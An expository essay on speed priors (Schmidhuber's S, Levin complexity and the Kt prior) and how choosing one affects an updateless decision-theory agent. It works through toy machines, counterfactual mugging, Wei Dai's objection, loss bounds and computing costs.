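# Speed priors and policies that are never revised: choosing a computable prior to commit from

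## Choosing a policy once from a prior

A prior assigns weights to possible worlds before any evidence comes in. In most theories of rational choice, an agent revises those weights as it learns. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent instead uses its original weights once to choose a complete plan of behaviour, then follows that plan whatever it observes. The choice of prior therefore matters a great deal. The best-known candidate is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which covers every world that a computer could generate, but which no computer can calculate. Speed priors, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced, avoid this problem by giving less weight to worlds that take long to compute.

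### Programs and the universal prior

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple computer with a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. A program is a string of bits that determines what such a machine does. A short program can print one thousand 9s, but a program that prints a random thousand-digit number has to contain more or less the whole number. Some machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other machine from a description of it. A laptop with unlimited memory would be one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that there are infinitely many universal machines. A task that takes a short program on one may take a long program on another, so measuring program length requires choosing one machine, called the reference machine.

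Now treat the history of a world as a string of bits, and the world itself as a program that prints the string. Solomonoff's prior, written M, gives a string x the weight

M(x) = the sum of 2^(-length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes only programs with no useless padding at the end. Rathmanner and Hutter equivalently describe M(x) as the probability that the reference machine's output begins with x when its input comes from coin flips. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so short programs dominate the sum, but every program has some weight.

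A toy machine with four programs shows the arithmetic. Program 0 prints 0000…, program 10 prints 0101…, program 110 prints 1111…, and program 111 runs forever and prints nothing. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Strings that begin with 0 get 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and strings that begin with 1 get 1/8. The remaining 1/8 goes to neither, because program 111 never prints a string. Such a weighting is a semimeasure, in which the weights of a string's continuations may add up to less than the weight of the string itself. In an ordinary probability distribution, they would add up to exactly that weight.

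### Why no computer can calculate M

The description of the toy machine included the fact that program 111 stays silent, but on a universal machine that information is missing. Someone who wants the weight of the strings beginning with 1 can run program 111 for a million steps, see no output, and still be unable to discard it, because it might print a 1 at the next step and raise the weight from 1/8 to 1/4. A general method for telling which silent programs stay silent would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved that no such method exists.

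One can still approximate M from below by running all programs in rotation, for more and more steps, and adding each program's weight to a total as soon as its output begins with x. The total approaches M(x) without ever exceeding it, but no one knows at any stage how large the remaining gap is. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe M as lower semicomputable but not computable.

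Choosing actions is harder than estimating weights. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, picks actions for their expected reward under a close relative of M. Leike and Hutter prove that no procedure can produce successive guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's actions. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, which is difficult to establish. If the agent accepts any action within a small margin of the best, they can construct a version whose guesses do settle, though nobody can tell when this has happened. An agent that reconsiders its choices can use provisional guesses, but one that picks a policy for good must commit to a guess that may not be final.

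### Two ways to use the same prior

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible sequence of observations. "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it if the sky is blue" is a policy for someone who will look at the sky once. With two possible skies and two possible actions, there are four policies, including two that take the same action under both skies.

Write P(w) for the prior weight of world w, and U(w, π) for the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows policy π. Updateless choice selects the policy π that maximises

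Σ P(w) · U(w, π), summed over all worlds w.

In Dai's original proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, worlds are programs that contain the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine, so a weighting of programs can serve as the agent's prior. The agent in that proposal chooses a separate output for each input as it arrives. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes Dai's later version, in which the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input, selects the best one, and from then on only looks up its outputs in that mapping.

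The more familiar agent waits. When it observes o, it sets the weight of every world that conflicts with o to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to one, and picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(w | o) · U(w, a).

The two agents differ in what they choose (a policy or an action) and in whether they condition on their observations. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, argue that an agent must both choose a policy and not condition on its observations to act as it would have committed to acting beforehand. If it chose a policy but first ruled out the worlds inconsistent with its observations, it would usually act as the ordinary updating agent does.

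A fixed policy can still react to evidence, and can look much like learning. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The best policy is to answer with the share of red balls among those left, which is 0.5 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An agent that updates would give the same answers, but the updateless agent never changes the weights of the 3,628,800 orders in which the balls might come out. After a red ball, the orders that begin with white keep their weight but have no effect on the best answer.

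### When the two agents act alike

If a policy affects a world only through the actions the agent takes in that world, the updateless sum splits into one part for each possible observation. The part for a grey sky contains only the grey-sky worlds and depends only on the policy's instruction for grey skies, so the agent can maximise each part separately. Conditioning on a grey sky discards the other parts and divides this one by a positive number, which doesn't change which action is best. The updateless agent and the agent that updates therefore make the same choice about the umbrella, ties aside. The argument extends to long sequences of choices, provided the agent remembers what it has seen and done.

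*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) studies a setting of this kind. Its example is a doctor whose loss depends on the disease and the treatment but not on the symptoms, which serve only as evidence. If the doctor has a single probability distribution, the best rule before seeing the symptoms is still the best rule afterwards. But if the doctor has a set of distributions and guards against the worst of them, the best plan made in advance can differ from the best choice after the observation, even though nobody is predicting anything.

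With one prior, the agreement breaks down when a world contains a predictor, meaning anything whose behaviour depends on what the agent would do in situations the agent is not in. The instruction for grey skies can then affect what happens under blue skies, so the agent can no longer maximise each piece separately. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a later piece on updateless theory, distinguishes an act's effects on the future from its effects on the past and on other branches. An agent that conditions on its own branch ignores the effects on other branches.

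### Counterfactual mugging

The standard illustration comes from Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict how people would act, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

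| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Expected value before the toss | Value once the coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The updating agent gives the heads world zero weight and keeps its money, while the updateless agent leaves both worlds at one half and pays. Omega can be fallible. If its prediction is right with probability r, whatever the agent's policy, then paying raises the chance of the prize after heads from 1 − r to r, which is worth the $100 when r exceeds 50.5 per cent. The coin can also be biased. With a perfect predictor, the agent should pay whenever the heads world has more than one hundredth of the weight of the tails world.

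Many people find paying absurd because, as Nesov notes, the coin has landed, the $10,000 will never arrive, and the offer will not come again. But agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two most common decision theories, refuse when Omega asks even though they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue more generally that an agent that selects policies can always choose to act as if it had conditioned on its observations, but an agent that conditions cannot always imitate one that selects policies. They conclude that the policy selector does better whenever the two differ.

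Paying does better when judged by the original prior, but it loses $100 when judged by what someone knows after seeing the coin land tails. Both sides accept the figures in the table but disagree about which of these standards should govern the act.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) has an equivalent card game in which an ordinary player, Bob, takes the place of a being like Omega. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. When her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer a high card when she shows nothing, so she loses a dollar on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she has visibly committed to never showing her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. Bob fills Omega's role by reasoning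 about what Alice would have done with the other card.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli work through the transparent Newcomb problem, which has larger stakes and no coin toss. An agent sees two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy expected the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that conditions on seeing the box full takes both, since the money is already there. The predictor usually foresees this, so the agent rarely finds the box full, and they calculate its expected winnings as $11,000. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when the million is there, and taking it otherwise, has an expected value of $990,010.

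Each of these problems specifies the weights, but in general the agent has to get them from its prior. A variant from the discussion under Nesov's post shows how much the best policy can then depend on worlds that the agent never meets. "No-mega" asks for nothing, but pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Suppose that a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is better once p passes about one third. Suppose that p = 0.4, and the agent opens the box and finds Omega, who has not yet tossed the coin. An agent that updated on this would now want to be an agent that pays. The updateless agent still refuses, because its calculation still gives a weight of 0.4 to the world with No-mega, which it now knows is not the actual one.

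If the prior gives too much weight to such a world, evidence can never correct the error. Nor can the agent add a world that it left out at the start. According to *Embedded Agency*, updateless choice works well when the prior already contains all the possibilities. This is a strong reason to want M, which includes every computable world, but M itself cannot be computed. A speed prior can be computed because it gives less weight to worlds whose histories the reference machine can produce only in very many steps. An updateless agent that chooses a speed prior commits itself to that discount permanently. In Nesov's problem, if the world in which Omega pays were slow enough to compute, its weight could fall below one hundredth of the other's, and the agent would refuse.

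## Ways to charge for computing time

Suppose two programs describe different worlds. Program F has 10 bits and runs for 2^10 steps, about a thousand. Program G has 8 bits and runs for 2^20 steps, about a million. The universal prior M ignores running time, so it gives G four times the weight of F. A prior that accounts for running time can either limit the number of steps or reduce a program's weight as the number of steps grows.

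Time-bounded complexity, a standard tool in complexity theory, is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within t steps. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that the limit is needed because the ordinary measure counts the shortest program however slow it is, and no algorithm can calculate it in general. But someone has to choose t first. If t is 2^15, F counts in full and G doesn't count at all. If t is 2^20, both count in full, even though G takes a thousand times as long.

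### Levin complexity

Levin complexity, written Kt, uses a price. For a string x,

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log2 of the running time of p), over all programs p that print x.

Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to the total as lengthening the program by one bit. The total is 10 + 10 = 20 for F and 8 + 20 = 28 for G. The survey *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) compares the measure that keeps the time bound fixed with the one that includes it in the result.

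A curve shows how these ways of penalizing computing time are related. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, plot the length of the shortest program for a string against the time allowed. The curve starts near the length of the string, because a program can copy the string out, and it drops wherever extra time makes a shorter program possible. Levin complexity is the lowest value of length plus log time on this curve.

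Levin complexity is computable, unlike the length of the shortest program. A program that copies out a string of n bits is little more than n bits long and, on a suitable machine, takes roughly n steps. Adding its length to the logarithm of its running time gives a total, c, of about n + log2(n). Any program with a lower total must be shorter than c bits and finish in fewer than 2^c steps, which leaves finitely many programs to run for a finite time. The silent program 111 on the toy machine can be stopped after enough steps, because its total would then exceed c even if it later printed the string.

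Leonid Levin devised the measure. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026; first published in 1984), he defines it with natural logarithms and observes that an algorithm can list all the strings of complexity n in time e^n. Up to a constant, no smaller measure has that property.

### Levin search and FAST

Levin's purpose was to search for solutions that are easy to check but may be hard to find, such as the factors of a large number. His method tries candidate answers in order of their Levin complexity rather than their length, and it solves any such problem as quickly as the best algorithm for it, up to a constant factor. That factor can be huge, because it grows exponentially with the length of the best algorithm.

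Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, keeps Levin's schedule for running programs but drops the search for a solution. The result is an algorithm called FAST, which computes every computable string. In phase i, it runs each program of length at most i for 2^(i − length) steps. Then it starts phase i + 1 and runs them all again from the beginning, for twice as long. On the toy machine, the first phases are short:

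| Program | Steps in phase 1 | Steps in phase 2 | Steps in phase 3 | Steps in phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |

Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the steps. Since no program here is the beginning of another, phase i never takes more than 2^i steps. Repeating the earlier work only about doubles the total.

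A program finishes in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i, so a string first appears in the phase given by its Levin complexity, rounded up. F first finishes in phase 20, which allows it 2^(20 − 10) steps, and G first finishes in phase 28.

Schmidhuber compares FAST with two other ways of computing everything. ALPHABET lists all strings in order of length, so it goes through around 2^n strings before it reaches a row of n ones. SIMPLE gives every second step to the first program on a list, every second remaining step to the second program, and so on. It slows each program by a constant factor, but program number 1,000 gets only one step in 2^1000. FAST slows a 10-bit program by a factor of about 2^11, even though it would come after more than a thousand others on a list ordered by length.

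### From phases to a prior

FAST also gives a sequence of approximations to M. The approximation from phase i, M_i(x), is the sum of 2^(−length) over the programs whose output begins with x by the end of that phase. Suppose that every program on the toy machine except 111 prints its first symbol in its first step. Then M_i(0) is 1/2 in phase 1 and 3/4 from phase 2 onwards, while M_i(1) is zero until phase 3 and 1/8 from then on. These final values equal M(0) and M(1).

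Schmidhuber's speed prior S takes a weighted sum of the approximations:

S(x) = 1/2 · M_1(x) + 1/4 · M_2(x) + 1/8 · M_3(x) + …

On the toy machine, strings that begin with 0 get 5/8 and strings that begin with 1 get 1/32. The ratio is 20 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 under M.

The halving comes from Schmidhuber's postulate that the strings the most efficient method of computing everything cannot produce within time t should have a combined weight inversely proportional to t. Schmidhuber takes FAST to be that method. Each phase of FAST runs about twice as long as the one before, so it should have half the probability. The strings that first appear after phase k then have a combined weight of at most 2^(−k), while the first k phases take about 2^(k+1) steps. The weight of a single string x is also at most 2^(−Kt(x)), up to a factor of two for rounding, because the phases before x first appears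 contribute nothing to it.

The postulate also reflects Schmidhuber's objection to M. No computable rule gives a phase by which the totals reach M(x), so he compares using M to choosing a phase of FAST at random while giving zero probability to every phase whose number can be computed. This would put all the probability on phases that use unlimited time, which he considers computationally unreasonable.

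### Sampling worlds with GUESS

A short procedure called GUESS draws strings at random with the probabilities that S assigns. It has three steps:

1. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set a budget of 2^i steps.
2. Run the reference machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to supply the bit, and halve the budget.
3. Stop when the number of steps taken exceeds the budget.

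The first stage gives a budget of 2 steps half of the time, 4 steps a quarter of the time, and so on. Each possible budget adds one step to the average. There are infinitely many possible budgets, so the average is infinite, even though each run ends with probability one.

GUESS makes it easy to see how S treats program length. To run F to the end, the coin must supply F's ten bits, which has probability 2^(−10). The machine halves the budget ten times while it reads them, so a run of 2^10 steps needs a starting budget of at least 2^20. The probability of that is 2^(−19). The ten bits reduce F's chances once because the coin has to produce them, and again because they use up the budget. For a program in general, the probability is within a factor of two of

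2^(−2 × length) / running time.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a monkey at a typewriter that must first type a limit on the running time and then the program. If the program has not stopped by the limit, the output is the empty string. This description leaves out that the number the monkey types must cover the program's length as well as its running time.

### Charging for length only once

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant, the Kt prior or S_Kt, that starts directly from Levin's cost:

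S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−length) / running time, over all programs for x.

The priors S and S_Kt are closely related. A program that first prints x in phase i prints it in every later phase too. Since the weights of the phases halve each time, all the later phases together add only as much as phase i. The number i is the program's Levin cost rounded up, so 2^(−i) is within a factor of two of 2^(−length) / running time. S multiplies this by another 2^(−length), because it weights the programs within each phase by their length. Leaving out that second factor, and just counting the programs that print x in each phase, gives S_Kt up to a constant factor. GUESS also samples from S_Kt, up to a constant factor, if the machine reads bits without halving the budget.

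Ignoring such constants, the weights of F and G are:

| Prior | Weight of F (10 bits, 2^10 steps) | Weight of G (8 bits, 2^20 steps) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(−10) | 2^(−8) | G ahead, 4 to 1 |
| S_Kt | 2^(−20) | 2^(−28) | F ahead, 256 to 1 |
| S | 2^(−30) | 2^(−36) | F ahead, 64 to 1 |

Both speed priors reverse M's ranking and favor F, the faster program, but S favors it by a smaller margin. F is two bits longer, and S penalizes those bits twice, while both priors penalize time equally.

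The difference can change a policy. In Nesov's problem, for instance, the agent pays only if the heads world has more than one hundredth of the tails world's weight. Suppose that each world gets nearly all its weight from one program, that the two programs take equally long to run, and that the heads program is four bits longer. The agent then pays under M or S_Kt, which give the heads world 1/16 of the tails world's weight, but refuses under S, which gives it 1/256.

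### How little weight slow worlds get

Filan and colleagues show that under S_Kt, all the strings that need more than t steps have a combined weight of at most 1/t. For a limit of a million steps, that is one millionth. Discounting each slow string would not guarantee a small total, because there are so many of them. The proof considers the strings that no program can print within t steps, and keeps only those whose every proper beginning some program can print in time. Every program for such a string runs for more than t steps, so it contributes less than 2^(−length) / t, where length is the program's length. None of these programs is the beginning of another, so their values of 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, which gives the bound.

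If a fast program prints a long history, much slower programs that print the same history add relatively little to its weight. Suppose a 10-bit program prints the first n symbols in n steps. It contributes 2^(−10) / n to their weight, while all the programs that take at least n² steps to print them together contribute at most 1/n². When n is a million, the slow programs' total is at most about one thousandth of the fast program's contribution, and this fraction keeps shrinking as n grows. Schmidhuber had proved this for S, and Filan and colleagues extend it to S_Kt. They know of no other distributions with both this property and the 1/t bound.

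Herrmann and Schmidhuber work out what this means for someone who has compressed a string as far as possible within some time limit and wonders whether more time would reveal a shorter program. Under M, the chance can be substantial soon after an improvement, but it falls exponentially with the gap since the last one. Under S, it is close to zero. They warn that this result is partly due to their time scale, which is based on the longest possible running times of programs that stop. These times grow faster than any computable function, and the effect is milder with more realistic ones.

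### Wei Dai's objection

Schmidhuber announced S on an internet mailing list on 6 December 2000, in a message titled *on formally describable universes and measures*. Eleven days later, Wei Dai objected to its double penalty for length. A random string of n bits has no program much shorter than itself. Earlier priors give it a weight of about 2^(−n), but S gives it about 2^(−2n). Dai could see why a prior might favour strings that are fast to compute, but not why it should make random strings so much less likely than necessary.

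Schmidhuber replied on 18 December that even the most generous priors give vanishing probability to truly random universes. They do give some probability to universes whose apparent randomness comes from a very slow algorithm, but S makes these unlikely. S therefore predicts that any apparent randomness comes from a fast algorithm.

The same day, Dai (2000) answered that this did not explain the second charge. A single random history may be very improbable, but there are so many that together they can have a lot of weight. Dai compared two ways for a program to begin. Beginning X contains the laws of physics and reads the rest of the program as random bits. Beginning Y contains the same laws but treats the rest as a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output looks random.

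Suppose that the history needs 100 random bits, the generator takes 20 bits, Y is 10 bits longer than X, and running times are equal. Under M or S_Kt, each of the 2^100 ways to continue X has a weight 2^100 times smaller than that of X alone, so the two factors cancel. The same happens with the 2^20 ways to continue Y, so X is ahead by 2^10 to 1 because it is shorter. Under S, each continuation of X has a weight 2^200 times smaller than that of X alone, so the 2^100 continuations together lose a factor of 2^100. The continuations of Y together lose only a factor of 2^20. Y loses another factor of 2^20 for its ten extra bits, which still leaves it ahead by 2^60 to 1.

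Dai concluded that each new bit should divide the probability by 2, not 4, because otherwise all apparent randomness must come from a pseudorandom generator, and one could in theory compute the whole history of the universe from a single tea leaf. Schmidhuber embraced this prediction of hidden regularity as part of a larger argument that our world is drawn from S.

In a further message, Dai suggested different phases. Phase i would run every program of up to 2^i bits for 2^i steps, without giving longer programs less time. The limit on length makes no difference, since a machine needs at least one step to read each bit. With these phases in Schmidhuber's formula, a program contributes about 2^(−length) / running time. Up to a constant factor, this is S_Kt, which Filan and colleagues defined sixteen years later.

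Schmidhuber objected that Dai's method, unlike FAST, does not compute every universe as quickly as that universe's fastest program, up to a constant. Trying all the programs takes far too long on an ordinary computer. Dai had imagined a computer that copies itself whenever it reads a new bit, so that all the programs run side by side and phase i takes only 2^i units of time. Schmidhuber rejected such machines because endless copying leads to uncountable sets, and he saw no evidence that we need those to explain the world.

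Much of the disagreement is about how to count the time a string takes. A program that contains n random bits can copy them out in about n steps. FAST needs about 2^n steps to reach the same string because it also runs many other programs. Schmidhuber's postulate counts FAST's steps, and S_Kt does not satisfy it in that form, because the combined weight of the n-bit strings, nearly all of them random, shrinks only polynomially in n under S_Kt, while the time FAST needs to produce them grows exponentially. Filan and colleagues prove a 1/t bound for S_Kt, where t counts only the steps of a string's own program. If a slow world means one whose own program runs for a long time, S_Kt already discounts it, and no further penalty for length is needed.

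### How steep the charge should be

M, S and S_Kt all give a program a weight of the form

2^(−a × length) / (running time)^b.

M has a = 1 and b = 0, S_Kt has a = 1 and b = 1, and S has a = 2 and b = 1. In *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, Baez and Stay (2010) study the whole range of such weightings by analogy with a gas, treating the logarithm of running time as energy and program length as volume. They ask when a computer can calculate the total weight of all programs that eventually stop, to any desired accuracy. It can't when a = 1 and b = 0, but it can for any computable b above zero, as long as a is at least 1. It does so by running all programs in rotation until the ones still running are so slow that their combined weight is negligible.

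Computability therefore doesn't determine b. With a = 1, the argument for the 1/t bound shows that slow strings have a combined weight of at most 1/t^b. F is two bits longer than G, but G takes 2^10 times as long to run, so F's weight is 2^(10b − 2) times G's. This factor is 256 at b = 1 and 8 at b = 1/2. The two programs have equal weight at b = 1/5, and below that G has more, as it does under M.

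In Nesov's problem, if the two worlds have programs of equal length, an agent using b = 1 refuses to pay once the heads world takes more than 100 times as long to compute as the tails world. With b = 1/2, the threshold is 10,000 times. Schmidhuber's reason for b = 1 is that a phase that takes twice as much computation should be half as likely. This rule is natural, but an agent could choose a milder penalty and still have a total it can compute. It could also choose a much harsher one, such as a weight that shrinks by a fixed factor with every step. This option matters when worlds contain simulations of other worlds.

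### Limits fixed in advance

A prior with a fixed limit of t steps gives zero weight to every history longer than t symbols, because printing n symbols takes at least n steps. So the limit has to grow with the length of the history. Vovk proposed a scheme of this kind in 1989, and Filan and colleagues compare it with their own.

Vovk's scheme deals with worlds that may involve chance, so each world is a probability distribution over histories. It uses two functions, α and γ, chosen in advance. A world counts as simple if the reference machine can calculate the probability of any history of length n in at most γ(n) steps, reading at most α(n) bits of that world's program. Vovk proves that a single method can predict every simple world if α grows logarithmically, γ grows polynomially, and both are quick to compute. This method runs in polynomial time, which no accurate approximation of S or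 S_Kt can do.

The weakness of this method is the choice of γ. If γ(n) is n³, a world that needs n⁴ steps falls outside the class, and the method may fail there. A larger γ would include more worlds but still exclude some. S_Kt needs no such choice, because it can learn to predict any world whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, whatever the polynomial.

An updateless agent cannot raise the limit later, so it would ignore a world beyond the limit however much is at stake there. S_Kt gives the same world a small positive weight, so that world can still affect the choice of policy if the stakes are large enough.

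## How well these priors predict and what they cost to compute

A prior over histories is also a forecasting rule. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is the weight of the history so far followed by a 0, divided by the weight of the history so far. Under M, these forecasts become accurate in every computable world. S and S_Kt are somewhat less accurate, but they are computable. Filan and colleagues found that S_Kt has better accuracy guarantees, while S takes far less time to compute. Both differences come from S's second penalty for length.

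### A limit on extra errors

Imagine a forecaster who announces each symbol of a binary history before seeing it. The forecaster then suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the announcement and the actual symbol. If a wrong announcement costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, the total loss is the number of errors. This forecaster relies on S_Kt and always makes the announcement with the lowest expected loss. An informed forecaster does the same but knows the world's true probabilities, written μ. Let L be the informed forecaster's expected loss over the first n symbols. Filan and colleagues prove that the S_Kt forecaster's expected loss exceeds L by at most

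2D + 2√(L · D),

where D grows no faster than a constant times log n.

The theorem requires μ to be estimable in polynomial time. This means that some program can calculate the probability of any history, to within a constant factor, in a number of steps polynomial in the history's length. A coin that lands heads three quarters of the time meets this condition. So does a world with elaborate laws and some randomness, as long as its probabilities can be calculated that quickly.

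Suppose that D is 20 after a million symbols and 30 after a billion, roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of symbols. In a deterministic world the informed forecaster never errs, so L is zero and the S_Kt forecaster makes at most 40 errors in the first million symbols. With the biased coin, the informed forecaster always announces heads and is wrong, on average, 250,000 times in a million. The S_Kt forecaster makes, on average, at most about 4,500 more errors than that, an increase of less than 2 per cent. After a billion symbols the increase is at most 0.07 per cent.

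### Why S_Kt learns

The proof compares S_Kt(x), the weight that S_Kt gives to a history x, with μ(x), the history's true probability. S_Kt dominates μ with coefficient g(n) if S_Kt(x) is at least μ(x)/g(n) for every history x of n symbols. The more slowly g grows, the fewer errors S_Kt can make.

To see why, suppose that the world is deterministic and a 10-bit program generates it, printing one symbol per step. After n symbols, S_Kt gives the true history a weight of at least 2^(−10)/n. Whenever the forecaster predicts the wrong symbol, S_Kt must have given the right one a probability of at most one half, so the weight of the true history falls by at least half. That weight starts at no more than 1 and is still above 2^(−30) after a million symbols, so the forecaster has made at most 29 errors by then. A forecaster using M would make at most 10, however long the history, because the weight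 M gives the true history never falls below 2^(−10). A forecaster using S would make at most about 40 over the same million symbols, because S gives the true history a weight of at least 2^(−20)/n, up to a constant factor.

In a random world no single program prints the history, so Filan and colleagues construct a decoder that produces each history from a short program. The decoder reads the program's bits as a binary fraction between 0 and 1, and it assigns each history an interval as wide as the history's probability. For the biased coin, with 0 for heads, the history 00 gets the interval from 0 to 9/16. Any program that starts with 0 represents a number below 1/2, which lies in that interval, so the decoder can print 00 after reading one bit. The history 11 gets the interval from 15/16 to 1, and the decoder must read the four bits 1111 before printing it. In general, a history x with probability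 μ(x) needs at most two bits more than −log2 μ(x).

The decoder calculates two probabilities for each symbol it prints. If each calculation takes polynomial time, so does the whole decoding. The reference machine can simulate the decoder with a fixed number of extra bits and a polynomial slowdown. S_Kt(x) is therefore at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial.

D in the theorem is the expected natural logarithm of μ(x)/S_Kt(x). This ratio is at most polynomial in n, so its logarithm grows at most in proportion to log n. An earlier theorem by Hutter, which holds for any prior, converts this bound on D into the limit on extra loss.

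### What the double charge does to random worlds

S penalizes program length twice, so the same programs give only the lower bound that S(x) is at least μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. The extra factor of μ(x) adds the entropy of the history to the limit on D. Entropy measures how much randomness the history contains, and for the biased coin it grows by about 0.56 per symbol, measured in natural logarithms. After a million symbols, the limit on D is above 560,000, and the limit on extra errors is larger than the number of symbols.

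In a deterministic world the entropy is zero, so Filan and colleagues can show that S makes only logarithmically many errors on any sequence that a program prints in polynomial time. The same argument would cover a world in which only the first ten symbols are random and the rest follow from them, but it fails when new randomness keeps arriving. They suspect that the result for random sequences is false for S, but they have no proof, and the published version of their paper leaves the question open.

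A forecaster using S might lose money on bets even if it made no more errors than the informed one. Suppose that S weighted histories of the biased coin by the square of their probability, so that odds of 3 to 1 on heads became 9 to 1. The forecaster would still predict heads every time, but it would treat a 75 per cent chance as a 90 per cent chance. Offered a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $5 on tails, it would expect to gain 40 cents a round but would lose 50 cents on average. Nobody has shown that S goes wrong in quite this way, but the example gives some support to Dai's complaint that S makes random histories much too improbable.

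### How beliefs converge

An agent also needs accurate probabilities for longer stretches of the future, which a low error count does not guarantee. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguishes several ways in which a prior's probabilities can approach the true ones. In the strongest, they converge for every hypothesis at once, including hypotheses about the whole infinite future, such as that all ravens are black. M achieves this in every computable world. In a weaker form, the probabilities converge only for the next few symbols. S_Kt is known to achieve a still weaker form in worlds that are estimable in polynomial time, where its probabilities for the next few symbols may continue to be wrong at some moments forever, but the fraction of such moments approaches zero.

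Leike gives an example of a learner that such a guarantee permits. The true sequence is all ones, and the learner assigns probability 1 to the next symbol being 1, except at rare steps when it gives 0 and 1 equal probability. If these are steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, there are only 19 of them in the first million steps, but they never stop. Each one halves the weight the learner gives to the true history, so after n steps that weight is still roughly 1/n. The proof for S_Kt uses only dominance with a polynomial coefficient, which this learner also has. The proof therefore doesn't rule out similar lapses in S_Kt or show when they would occur.

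### How long the calculation takes

Both priors are infinite sums, so in practice a computer has to stop adding at some point. Filan and colleagues run Schmidhuber's algorithm FAST phase by phase, add up the contributions to the string's weight, and stop when the missing part can be at most a small fraction ε of the total. They obtain these computing times:

| Task | S | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an arbitrary string of n bits | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
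| The same task in polynomial time | Impossible | Impossible |
| Weights of both continuations of a sequence that is computable in polynomial time | Polynomial in n | Exponential in a polynomial of n |

In computing S, all the phases after phase k together add at most 2^(−k) to a string's weight. A string of length n has a weight of at least 2^(−2n), up to a polynomial factor, because one of the programs copies it out. So the computation can stop after a little more than 2n phases, which take about 2^(2n) steps.

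For S_Kt, the missing programs are either slow or long. Those that take more than 2^k steps add at most 2^(−k), as before. But those longer than k bits could together add as much as 1/(k + 1), because S_Kt penalizes their length only once and reading k + 1 bits need not take more than k + 1 steps. The missing part therefore shrinks so slowly that the computer needs around 2^n phases to get it below a fraction of 2^(−n), and the last of these phases takes around 2^(2^n) steps.

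The following table leaves out polynomial factors, the factor 1/ε, and the unknown constants that depend on the reference machine. The times assume a billion steps per second.

| Length of string | Steps for S, about 2^(2n) | Time for S | Steps for S_Kt, about 2^(2^n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 million | 1 millisecond | A number with 309 digits |
| 20 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | A number with about 316,000 digits |
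| 40 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years | A number with about 331 billion digits |

Forty bits can store five letters of ordinary computer text. A machine a billion times faster would need two weeks to compute S at that length, and the extra speed would make no noticeable difference for S_Kt.

An algorithm that can toss coins can estimate S_Kt much faster. If the reference machine reads its program from coin tosses, S_Kt(x) is the average of 1/t, where t is the time at which its output first begins with x (the value is zero if that never happens). The algorithm estimates this average by running the machine many times and stopping any run that takes too long. About 2^n runs of at most 2^n steps each are enough, again ignoring polynomial factors and the dependence on the desired accuracy. The total is about 2^(2n) steps, comparable to the time needed for S. The estimate is only probably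 accurate, but more runs can make the chance of a bad estimate arbitrarily small.

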